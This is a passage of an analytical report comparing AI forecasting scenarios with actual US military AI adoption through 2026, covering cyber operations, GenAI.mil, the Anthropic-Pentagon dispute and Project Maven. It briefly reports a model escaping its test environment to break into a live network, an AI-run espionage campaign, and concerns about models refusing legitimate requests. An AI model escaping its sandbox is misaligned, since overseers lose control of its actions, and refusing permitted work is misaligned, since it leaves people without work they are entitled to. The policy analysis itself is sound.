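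AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. As a worst case, Alexander asks readers to assume that China has hidden the rest and is using them to train the most dangerous military AI it can, and that America may be doing the same. The group calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) and a decisive advantage. This is one reason the plan aims to finish its work by about 2040.

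In Plan A, slow military adoption would give the other side extra time to respond to a government that cheated. A government can hide a data centre more easily than it can hide an army learning to fight in a new way, which involves exercises, new units and thousands of people who might talk. To keep its AI secret, a cheating government would have to limit itself to uses that need few people, such as hacking, or delay most of its troops' training until after it had revealed the AI. In AI 2027, an adoption lag would instead be an error in the forecast.

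The deal also has to prevent a military imbalance from growing openly. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, note that the economy would roughly double every year even under this slowdown. Alexander calculates that if America grew by 150 percent a year and China by 100 percent, America's economy would be about nine times larger relative to China's after ten years, and it "could easily crush its rival". The plan therefore confines AI-assisted growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor. AI 2027 also has special economic zones, but its governments use them to build weapons as fast as they can.

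Both countries also deliberately leave their AI data centres open to attack so that each can punish the other, which the plan calls mutually assured compute destruction. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman describes a proposal to put Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. He objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, and that being vulnerable doesn't necessarily make anyone safer. Destroying a data centre would be easy for the armed forces, who already have the bombs and missiles to do it. The threat would be more frightening if they came to depend on AI running in those data centres, because they would then lose much of their ability to fight if the centres were destroyed.

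In the mid-2030s the two countries stop at AI about as capable as the best human experts and use it to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI to have the goals its makers intend. The pause could give armed forces more time to adopt AI than any of the faster scenarios. When models improve every few months, one may be out of date before a force finishes testing it. If the deal let armed forces use these models, they would have several years to test, train with and write doctrine for AI whose abilities stayed roughly the same.

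Around 2040, once researchers are very confident that the AIs are aligned, governments hand them what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer of government. This is a larger transfer of authority than any that AI 2027 spells out. Human leaders still make policy, but an AI controls the nuclear missiles and can refuse to launch them. Verification comes before authority, the reverse of the order in Aschenbrenner's scenario. That verification takes about a decade, with enormous numbers of AIs working on it, which suggests how hard the AI 2027 team now thinks it would be to justify that much trust.

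### Slower and less certain futures

*Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), contains five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ in whether automated research produces rapid gains or progress levels off, and in whether one actor dominates AI or several compete. In the Plateau scenario, a shortage of training data holds AI back, and models still make mistakes in basic reasoning in 2026. By 2027, developers are turning to smaller, cheaper models that run locally and suit particular languages and communities.

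AI did not stall in this way in 2026. The Plateau is still useful for thinking about adoption, because a delay in developing the technology is different from a delay in using it. Smaller models might even reach fighting units sooner. A ship could run one on its own computers, without the fast link to a distant data centre that Lavelle identified as an obstacle, and a commander could keep using it if an enemy jammed communications. An army might therefore gain more from a mediocre model that works everywhere than from a brilliant one available only at headquarters, at least for the first few years.

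Countries can also adopt AI at different speeds. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a report from an expert workshop, urges governments to prepare for a full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. It lists the risk that some nations will decline economically and militarily because they adopt AI too slowly. AI 2027 and *Situational Awareness* focus on who builds the best AI first. The workshop's warning allows for the possibility that a country could come second in that race and still end up with the stronger army by adopting AI faster.

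*Strong Artificial Intelligence*, Ben Zweibelson's article for the US Marine Corps University's press, takes a military perspective. It predicts AGI in a decade or sooner, and its opening scenario ends in a final, destructive conflict. Zweibelson argues that the "Free World" needs a new philosophy of war, both to win the race to AGI and to avert the existential risks that the winner would still face. He wants the military profession to advise policymakers, companies and universities on this.

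His proposal is a philosophy of war, and it is far too abstract for a battalion to use as a manual. But he begins with how officers think about war, which AI 2027 leaves out, and wants them to start rethinking it before the technology arrives. An early start seems sensible, since the US Navy took more than a decade to develop carrier doctrine and a decade's warning might not be enough.

### The dates compared

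Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote AI 2027 and AI 2040, thinks a plan is more likely to contain hidden difficulties if nobody has worked through it as a concrete scenario. In *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) includes *Situational Awareness* among the proposals that nobody has publicly worked through in nearly as much depth as his own. Military adoption looks like one of those difficulties. AI 2027 shows that even a detailed scenario can fail to deal with it, but the omission is easier to find because readers can use the scenario's dates to see which months are missing.

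The table compares the dates in these three works, which are less firm than they look. *AI 2027* added a note in November 2025 explaining that 2027 had been its single most likely year for AGI at the time of publication, and that its median estimates were somewhat later.

| Scenario | Superintelligence | Military effect | Adoption steps described |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, race ending | December 2027 | Mid-2028, when commanders speed up deployment | Contract, clearances for company staff, trials of older models, persuasion of commanders |
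| AI 2027, slowdown ending | April 2028 | February 2028 for cyberattacks, May 2028 for robots and drones | Contract, clearances for company staff, conversion of factories |
| *Situational Awareness* | By 2030 | Early 2030s, when the US arsenal is probably obsolete; possibly at once through hacking | Government project, funding from Congress, secure site, civilian control at the top |
| AI 2040, with the deal | 2040 (2030 without it) | Around 2040, when aligned AI takes control of nuclear missiles | About a decade of alignment research before the transfer of authority |

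## Which military functions the scenarios give to AI first

A single date for military adoption hides a lot of variation between functions. Hackers can use a better AI model on the day it arrives, while a drone squadron also needs the hardware. *AI 2027* reflects some of this variation. Its 2026 contract covers cyber work, data analysis and research. The race ending doesn't cover command and weapons until mid-2028, where a footnote lists five ideas for what the AI might do, with the caveat that the list is very incomplete.

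Two of the five are weapons. Undersea drones would find and follow enemy nuclear submarines, ready to attack them all at once so that none could retaliate. Small attack drones would fly without a control signal. Spies could smuggle them in and launch swarms at bases and data centres from a few kilometres away. Agent-5 would do the other three: analysing intelligence, commanding forces, and running espionage and counterespionage.

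The table lists the functions in the order the scenarios tend to automate them. The last column is an assessment of the minimum that has to change before AI helps.

| Function | When AI takes part in *AI 2027* | What has to change first |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Contract in late 2026; effective attacks by early 2028 | Software and permission, plus some training and a way into the target |
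| Intelligence analysis | Contract in late 2026; trials of older models by August 2027 | Software, permission and access to secret data, plus some training |
| Weapons research | Contract in late 2026; new designs during 2028 | Software and permission for the design; laboratories, test ranges and factories for the weapon |
| Command and control | Mid-2028 in the race ending | Software, networks, training, doctrine and a transfer of authority |
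| Autonomous weapons | May 2028 in the slowdown ending, mid-2028 in the race ending | Hardware, supplies, training, doctrine and rules for using force |

The order of the last two functions is uncertain, because the slowdown ending has robots built for war in May 2028 but gives no date for AI in command. *Situational Awareness* also puts hacking first, as something a superintelligence might do before wide deployment. The order applies to general-purpose models. Narrower target-finding software, such as Project Maven, began years earlier.

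### Cyber operations

Cyber operations require almost no production after the research is done. Once a model has found a flaw in a program and written the code to exploit it, nobody has to manufacture anything. Testing is also easy, because operators can let the AI practise in a sandbox, an isolated network where mistakes do no harm.

Many defensive actions, unlike a torpedo launch, can also be undone, which makes it easier to let AI take them. Project Griffin is a US Army pilot for AI agents that defend its networks without waiting for a human analyst. According to SC Media's *Army seeks AI agents for cyber defense amid evolving threats* (2026), it will have a master kill switch and an undo function for actions such as changing a firewall.

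Events since 2025 support putting cyber first. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) recounts that in autumn 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported the first large espionage campaign conducted almost entirely by AI. In July 2026 a model escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's live network. By mid-August, suspected Chinese actors had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government bodies in an Asian country. The consultancy Booz Allen sells cyber services and is arguing for more spending on them, but these are specific incidents, not forecasts.

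American agencies have used frontier models for similar work. In June 2026 an official told the Associated Press that Mythos, an Anthropic model with tightly restricted access, had found vulnerabilities in highly secure government systems within hours during a test, though it hadn't necessarily been able to exploit them in that time (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). Senator Mark Warner had made a stronger claim, telling a hearing that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours. The official's account is safer to rely on, and the result it describes is still impressive.

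There is good evidence that the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and hacks foreign networks, has access to the model, but only weak evidence that it has used the model to attack anyone. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) relays a press report of such use and of about six Anthropic engineers working inside the agency. *АНБ готує Anthropic Mythos для використання в кіберопераціях* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the same story, cautions that possibly neither the engineers nor the model is taking an active part in hacking.

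That same month, permission was a bigger obstacle than software. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* that the government's civilian cyberdefence agency had the model but no clear White House guidance about it. A week later, DiMolfetta (2026) published *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. An agency can lose a model overnight this way, and presumably regain it as quickly, so such a delay could last a week or a year depending on politics.

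The Army shows more clearly how a unit starts to rely on AI agents. Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 with nearly a dozen people. It began with a few roles, such as data engineers and analysts who look for ways into a network. Lawrence (2026) reports in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* that by October the task force had mapped out an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents. The agents train in a sandbox and then work on the Army's real network, while people check their work and retrain them. The head of Army Cyber Command, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said it loosens the restrictions in steps and that no agent had yet strayed.

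About six months after the task force was created, agents were doing supervised work on a live network. That is close to operational use, though Eubank did not say that any unit would struggle without them. Real cyber adoption seems somewhat ahead of *AI 2027*, in which the Pentagon does not see a model nearly as good as the best human hackers until February 2027.

Procurement has also been quick. Project Griffin received more than a hundred proposals by its 27 August deadline, and the Army narrowed these to ten and then to two. *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (Harper, 2026) named the two companies, Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology, on 28 October.

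Offensive work is at an earlier stage. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes documents on ECHOTRIBBLE, a new Army programme for agents that would move through an enemy's systems autonomously and "neutralize" targets, which could mean disabling or deleting them. The Army was still answering questions from potential contractors. Deleting something from an enemy's system is harder to reverse than a firewall change, so progress on defensive agents may not carry over to offensive ones.

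Cyber operations depend more on software than any other military function, but a whole force still needs new training and some central organisation to use AI well in them, and these are not yet in place. US Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations on computer networks, requested $5 million for AI in cyber operations in fiscal 2026 and $138 million for fiscal 2027. But an official told Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*, that everyone was doing their own "home brew" thing. The Pentagon is also making AI a basic requirement in training its cybersecurity staff, according to Vincent (2026), in *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training*.

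A cyberattack needs a way into its target. In *AI 2027*, the American retaliatory cyberattack of February 2027 fails because China has cut its main AI site off from outside networks. A year later, far better AI agents get results mostly by bypassing the site's defences and targeting its chip supply, its few human staff and its electricity. Against the best-protected targets, someone may still have to bribe an engineer or tamper with a shipment.

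### Intelligence analysis and espionage

Analysis needs about as little setup as cyber does. An agency has to put a model on a classified network, connect it to the right data and decide who may use it. The product is a report, which commanders already know how to read. An agency can also compare the old and new methods side by side for a few months before relying on the new one, which an army can't do with an untested way of commanding a division.

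*AI 2027* estimates that close to a million people work in the American intelligence community, and expects Agent-5 to give each piece of data more attention than they can, at much lower cost. General-purpose models can already do part of this work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* observes that by May 2026 leading models could search and summarise large bodies of text, although their performance was uneven. The Army's agents also do analysts' work, but on computer networks, a narrower job than judging a foreign government's intentions.

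Better analysis can't make up for images that satellites never took, and acting on more reports takes more people with the time to do it. The bottleneck may therefore move from the analysts to the sensors and the staff officers. Of the espionage tasks in the footnote, hacking and surveillance are mostly software. Cultivating sources and interrogating people depend on human relationships, and it seems doubtful that an AI could persuade a frightened official to commit treason sooner by thinking faster.

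### Weapons research

Superhuman AI could design a weapon in a week, because design takes mostly thought. Engineers would still have to build and test a prototype, and a factory would have to get tools, parts and explosives. The armed forces would then need spares, storage, instructions and enough of the weapons to make a military difference.

*AI 2027* suggests that the navy might need a few thousand undersea drones. A drone meant to follow a submarine for two months needs at least one two-month trial at sea, and if it fails in week seven, the engineers have to fix it and start again. Simulation can reduce the number of trials, as the scenario assumes for its robots, but the robots' designers still need some real experiments. A steady flow of better designs can also delay production, because a factory can't make thousands of drones until someone settles on a design.

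*AI and International Security* (2026), an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, gives an example of research advancing faster than hardware. If AI made progress in undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030, the decade to 2040 would contain a century of ordinary progress. Before the last of twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines made its first deployment, the science would already be fifty years beyond the level otherwise expected when that submarine retires.

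This is a good reason to worry that submarines could be defeated, but it doesn't establish when. The attacker would still have to build the new sensors and deploy them at sea. Slow construction would also hurt the defender, possibly more, because sensors may be quicker to build than a replacement for a submarine fleet.

There is much less evidence on AI in actual military research than in cyber. Vincent (2026), in *Army turning to AI in its fight against biological threats*, reported in October that AI was part of the Army's new biodefence strategy, which shows intent but not results. In February, Pruet and colleagues wrote that one of the main open questions was when and how AI will speed up militarily important science. Models have improved a lot since then, but there is no public case of a frontier model designing a weapon that a force then fielded. Placing military research third in the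 order therefore rests more on reasoning than on evidence.

### Command and control, and autonomous weapons

*AI 2027* justifies putting Agent-5 in command on the grounds that it is by far the best American strategist in every wargame and simulation. That is a strong argument for asking its advice, but letting it direct forces would require more. The AI would need networks that join up the services' sensors and weapons, which the Pentagon has been trying to build under the name Joint All-Domain Command and Control. Officers would need to know which of the AI's orders they could question, and every unit in an operation would have to adopt the new way of working at the same time, whereas an intelligence office can start using AI on its own.

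Safeguards add further steps to adoption. The Federation of American Scientists wants high-risk uses, including cyber operations and military decision support, to go through independent review and approval that gets stricter as the risk rises. It also wants audit logs and tests of how people behave when working with the system. A cyber unit can do some of this in a sandbox, but an army would need to hold exercises.

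Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, thinks AI's military impact depends mainly on how well forces assimilate it. He compares a force that can't assimilate it to someone with a feast in front of them and their jaw wired shut.

Autonomous weapons also need assimilation and hardware. The attack drones in the footnote fly without a signal, so an enemy can't jam their link to an operator. But the superhuman AI in the data centre can't steer them either, so each drone has to carry software good enough to find its own target. The Pentagon is trying to buy useful numbers of drones and autonomous aircraft built with today's technology through programmes such as Replicator and Collaborative Combat Aircraft.

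If superhuman AI produced new weapons quickly, militaries would probably adopt something like the smuggled drones in the footnote first. A small intelligence unit that already knows how to move equipment and people across borders could operate them on its own. The footnote's other weapon, submarine hunters, would need ships to launch and recover them, crews to maintain them, and a way to order thousands of them to strike at once through seawater, which blocks most radio signals.

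### Whether the early functions would be enough

Delays in other military functions would matter much less if cyber operations and intelligence could shift the military balance without new platforms. In *AI 2027*, defence officials wonder in August 2027 whether a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless". In the scenario's slowdown ending, cyberattacks slow Chinese AI progress by 40 percent. Better intelligence could also shift the balance with existing weapons, since an ordinary missile is far more dangerous when its operator knows exactly where to aim it.

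The usual reply is that conventional forces still have to exploit these effects. Hacking a radar helps only until its crew restores it, so aircraft have to be in the right place before then, and their commanders must trust the hackers enough to risk their pilots. The location of a mobile missile launcher is useful only if somebody can strike the launcher before it moves. Defenders will have AI too, and *AI 2027* itself cites a theoretical paper as predicting that better AI will eventually favour the defence in cyberspace.

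Which side is right depends on what the attacker wants. A government needs hackers and spies, but hardly any army, to steal a model, sabotage a data centre or slow a rival's research, so the early functions could be enough on their own. It might also use them to win concessions in a crisis if a rival feared that its command networks had failed, although a frightened nuclear power might escalate instead. Taking or defending Taiwan requires control of the sea and the ground after the networks are restored. Destroying a nuclear arsenal also requires weapons that can reach every launcher and submarine.

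But the reply implies a shorter lag than the historical one. Existing forces could exploit a cyberattack with weapons they already know. They would need training and some new doctrine to act on the AI's information and time their operations around its attacks, but they wouldn't need a new fleet. Preparing them could plausibly take a year or two of hard practice, compared with about fifteen years for American carriers.

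## Commercial AI models inside the Pentagon, 2025 to 2026

In *AI 2027*, the Pentagon contracts with OpenBrain in late 2026 and integrates its AI slowly. The real Pentagon made comparable agreements with four AI companies in July 2025, and by September 2026 about 1.7 million of its staff had used a commercial model at work. That is fast adoption for an organisation of its size. There is much less evidence that it has changed how the armed forces fight.

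### From the 2025 agreements to GenAI.mil

According to Breaking Defense (2025), a Pentagon task force spent almost 18 months studying generative AI before endorsing it as an area for investment. Later, on 14 July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO, 2025).

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. But security officials took 18 months to vet Anthropic before clearing it to support classified projects. In *AI 2027*, most of OpenBrain's employees get their security clearances within two months. Clearing a company is different from clearing an employee, but even a single engineer waits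 most of a year, according to Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026).

A month after the awards, *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* (Plumb and Horowitz, 2025) argued that the Pentagon had not moved beyond experimenting with AI. Radha Iyengar Plumb used to run CDAO, which the Pentagon had just moved from its senior leadership to its research arm. She and Michael Horowitz predicted that the move would make officers think AI wasn't ready and push AI projects back into the slow ordinary budget process. They wanted the Pentagon to use AI at scale for jobs the technology could already do, such as drafting contracts in hours instead of weeks. Plumb was obviously attached to the office, but their complaint was reasonable at the time because successful trials weren't becoming everyday tools.

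Four months later the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a website that offered Google's Gemini to anyone with a military identity card and access to the unclassified network. Staff may enter sensitive information but not classified information. The launch was abrupt. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* that a pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on work computers, and that people in one senior Army official's office wondered if hackers had put it there. The platform still passed a million users in two months, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. Plumb and Horowitz were too pessimistic about the research arm, at least on access.

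### What the user numbers measure

The best-known figures come from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) reports that he told a think-tank audience on 12 June that there had been just 80,000 AI users in December. He said 1.5 million people, out of three and a half million, now used AI "every day".

The claim that 1.5 million people use GenAI.mil every day is almost certainly wrong. Two weeks later, CDAO (2026) reported that just over 1.6 million people had ever used the platform. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reported 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts by late May. That is about 44 prompts per user in five and a half months, or two a week. At one prompt each per day, 1.5 million people would have reached 57 million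 in less than six weeks.

Some offices may rely heavily on the platform, which an average doesn't show. Staff have also built hundreds of thousands of agents, AI tools set up to carry out particular tasks. But an agent that somebody built once and forgot adds as much to that total as one that a whole office depends on.

Michael's examples of how people use GenAI.mil are mostly paperwork, such as writing job descriptions or drafting an annual report to Congress from uploaded documents in five hours instead of 200. He said he was talking about the average employee, not the people fighting in Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. The time saved is worthwhile if the reports are accurate, but Fortune (2026) judged in June that the quality of the work was still unproven.

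By then about 50,000 people had signed up for training, roughly one for every thirty users, and there was a waiting list. Horowitz and Kahn's findings on automation bias suggest that a workforce with wide access but little training is poorly prepared to catch mistakes. A mistake in a job description does little harm, but the habit of not checking could carry over to more serious work.

In June, CDAO shut down an older search tool for the Pentagon's 50,000 policy documents and moved the service to GenAI.mil, although the replacement was still a test version. This small change suggests that the platform will last, because staff who need to look up a policy now have a reason to use it even if they aren't interested in AI.

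### The January 2026 strategy

In a memo on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first", writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). He told CDAO to get new models to users within 30 days of their public release. He also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. Seven "pace-setting projects", including GenAI.mil and a network of agents for managing battles, had six months to give their first demonstrations.

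Hegseth's plan at least addresses doctrine and training, parts of the adoption problem that *AI 2027* skips. Each service chief and regional commander had to appoint someone to develop AI alongside ways of fighting, and exercises that made no meaningful use of AI could lose funding. In June, President Trump reinforced the 30-day target in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11.

The results so far are mixed. The Pentagon missed its July deadline for the demonstrations, according to Kane and Chaudhry, and by mid-August it had said nothing about the projects' status. About two months after GenAI.mil launched, the Pentagon announced that ChatGPT would join the platform, but staff didn't get access until 31 August, more than six months later. By then OpenAI had held a Pentagon contract for over a year, and the product was for unclassified work. The 30-day target may be easier to meet for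 updates once a company's first model is on the platform.

A board that waives rules also can't supply things the Pentagon doesn't have. Kane and Chaudhry list five shortages:

- The workforce has too few machine-learning engineers, and too few operators trained to notice when a fluent model is making things up.
- Computing facilities that the Pentagon owns need six to eighteen months for accreditation, and classified or complex ones can need more than two years.
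- Data from military operations often belongs to the contractor whose system collected it.
- Evaluation depends heavily on tests that the suppliers provide.
- Authority to operate, the security approval that software needs before it can run on a government network, can take twelve to eighteen months.

In a mid-2026 survey of Pentagon decision-makers, none reported getting that last approval in under six months. Gemini's arrival in December suggests that some products can be approved faster, perhaps because the cloud services they run on were already approved.

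### Classified networks and testing

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced that eight companies would put AI on its classified networks: SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Their products can run at Impact Level 6, which covers secret data, and at Level 7, a semi-official label for the most highly classified systems. But Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) notes that some of the contracts were unfinished and that the Pentagon gave no date for the models' availability. The announcement is good evidence that the companies had permission to deploy their AI, but it doesn't establish that anyone was using the new models.

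Secret work also needs data centres that are cut off from the commercial cloud. The Pentagon has asked Congress for close to $30 billion for AI computing in fiscal 2027. The military might be able to copy a superhuman AI in an afternoon but still have to wait for an accredited building before running it for secret work.

Before a model reaches a targeting cell, it should have a security review to determine whether the software would endanger the network, and a separate capability evaluation to test whether it does what the supplier claims and how it fails. Kane and Chaudhry would make security approval provisional for models that change every few months, because the reviewed version is often obsolete before the paperwork is finished. They would not relax the capability evaluation, but they find that no Pentagon office has enough people to do it.

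Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon's operational testing office lost about half its staff in 2025. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026) puts the cuts at nearly 74 percent of its staff and 80 percent of its budget. Congress authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and an oversight committee for AI, but by August 2026 the Pentagon had missed its deadlines for all three.

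Cutting tests gets a model onto the network sooner, but officers may take longer to rely on it. A defence official told Steckler about a warship captain who put off installing an AI-based update during the 2024 fighting with Yemen's Houthis, unsure about using the system in combat. This is only one anecdote, but the captain's decision seems sensible, because an officer who has seen no convincing test results has little reason to trust a ship to the software.

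### Eight barriers

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, sorts the obstacles into eight groups: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industrial capacity, testing, integration into units, and human oversight. He uses autonomous drones as his main case and argues that most of the obstacles also apply to other military AI. Unlike drones, software doesn't need factories, and it is cheaper to test, though it still needs data centres. The military must still persuade hundreds of thousands of officers and sergeants that the software will help them.

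Steckler gives two examples of how slowly that can go. The Army started work on a new fitness test in 2013 and settled on one in 2025. It also spent about a decade pairing Apache helicopters with Shadow drones. The drones took too long to launch and couldn't fly in some weather that the helicopters could handle, and some units left them behind when they went to war. The Army still named Steckler's own squadron its top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to the pairing.

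The Shadow story is a reason to be cautious about the GenAI.mil figures. Under Hegseth's memo, funding for AI tools depends mainly on their usage and their effect on the mission. Usage is far easier to count, so units have a reason to log in even when a tool doesn't help them, and headquarters could mistake logins made out of obedience for adoption.

In a total war against an equal opponent, Steckler expects political and bureaucratic obstacles to fall first, and military culture to change once the harm from old methods becomes obvious. He expects shortages of parts and the work of fitting new systems into units to last longer. This is largely what adoption-capacity theory would predict.

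### The Anthropic dispute

Adoption can also reverse. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law didn't address the surveillance AI made possible. Both restrictions were only contract terms, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

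On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government shut a company out of defence contracts over dangers such as spying or sabotage. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth applied the label in early March. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contracts and began removing Claude, but required the company to keep providing it for up to six months.

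Hegseth had issued the two designations under different laws, and courts have ruled differently on them. On 27 August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, and blocked the government-wide ban. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations.

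Anthropic can't switch off a model that the Pentagon is already running, as the government conceded in the California case. The model could still refuse a request because of its training. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. The Pentagon uses a different version. The concern about refusals has some basis, but it applies to other companies' models too, and testing would address it more directly than a ban.

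On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can use the law that the appeals court considered to keep Anthropic out of its contracts. However, the California judge noted in August that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on the company's Mythos model.

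Replacing Claude takes time as well as money. The Pentagon found willing companies easily, announcing its eight classified-network suppliers only nine weeks after the ban. Rebuilding the work around a new model is harder. Central Command used Claude inside Maven, its targeting software, during the 2026 war with Iran, and an intelligence official credited Claude with raising the number of targets staff could process from 1,000 a day to 5,000. Anyone replacing Claude has to connect another model to the same data, find out how that model fails and retrain the people who use it. Because there is so little independent testing, they may discover some of the failures during operations.

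Michael concluded that it is "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". With several suppliers on the same network, the next dispute should be less disruptive. In *AI 2027*, though, OpenBrain is so far ahead that no other American company could replace it. A government in that position would have to accept the company's terms, use a weaker model or force the company to cooperate. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act suggests that an administration would at least consider forcing it.

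### How far the Pentagon has got

The dates below are for general-purpose commercial models, as of early December 2026. They leave out older, narrower military AI.

| Stage | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 2024 for some agencies; December 2025 for most staff | Early use of Claude; launch of GenAI.mil on the unclassified network |
| Operational use | By spring 2026 | Central Command's use of Claude within Maven |
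| Institutional footing | Partial | A strategy, budget requests and some training exist, but there is little sign of settled doctrine or adequate testing |
| Force-wide integration | Not reached | About half the workforce has tried GenAI.mil, mainly for office work |

An appeals court order of April 2026, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), dates the use of Claude "in connection with various military operations" to 2024. Some units may therefore have relied on it earlier than the table suggests. Claude went from access to operational use in two years at most, compared with about thirteen for American aircraft carriers. But it reached Central Command through Maven, which the Pentagon had been developing since 2017. Maven already had the data, the users and a place in the headquarters, and without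 such a system Claude would probably have taken much longer to matter in a war.

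## Project Maven, 2017 to 2026

The Pentagon spent nine years building and rolling out the targeting software that brought Claude into the Iran war. Project Maven began in 2017 as a small team trying to get computers to label objects in drone video. Its main product, Maven Smart System, now puts intelligence, maps and strike planning on one screen, and more than 100,000 people use it. Maven's dates are probably a better check on the scenarios than those of any other American AI programme, because Maven has gone from a founding memo to use in a major war.

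### From drone video to a map of targets

Bob Work, then deputy defense secretary, created Project Maven on 26 April 2017 with a two-page memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)*. Drones hunting the Islamic State were filming far more than analysts could watch. Work told the team to label data, find algorithms and computing power, and fit the results into existing programmes in 90-day sprints. The team started with six people, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and cost about $70 million in 2017, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *The Pentagon tries to win hearts and minds in Silicon Valley*.

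The software reached the field that December, less than eight months after the memo. *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (Government Executive, 2017) reported that at a site in the Middle East, the software identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time within days, and about 80 percent after just over a week of updates. Katrina Manson's 2026 book on Maven, which draws on more than 200 interviews, gives a less favorable account of an early deployment in Somalia. According to Kraus's review of the book, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (2026), special operators there found the software useless and disconnected it, and its detections were wrong more than half the time. The two accounts may concern different sites, but Manson's deserves more weight because she was writing long after anyone needed to promote the pilot.

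In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson explains what went wrong. The algorithms judged each frame of video separately, so the labels flickered on and off, and they labelled everything in sight. The team also struggled to connect the algorithms to old systems and get them through security checks. Maven then sent someone who understood the analysts' work to sit with them and tune the display. During one live raid, the software detected a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen. By the end of 2018, Maven had reached more than 60 sites, though many potential users remained reluctant.

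Google supplied some of the early algorithms. Its employees protested when they found out, and in 2018 Google decided not to renew its contract. Its algorithms stayed in use in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. Another company maintained them until early 2020, when Apple bought that company and stopped the work.

Google had also planned to build a map display, similar to Google Earth but for use in war. Colonel Drew Cukor, the Marine who ran Maven, took that idea to Palantir, a data-analysis company, which developed a pilot over about six months in competition with others. The pilot became Maven Smart System. One member of the Maven team later said that the resistance at Google had caused a delay that cost lives. It's hard to know how much time the project lost, since the algorithms were still poor and a replacement for the display came fairly quickly.

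### How a target moves through the system

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, demonstrated the software in March 2026, and DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes what he showed. Together with Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study of how the Army developed the system, it gives roughly this sequence:

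1. The software puts drone video, satellite images, intelligence reports and the positions of friendly forces on one map.
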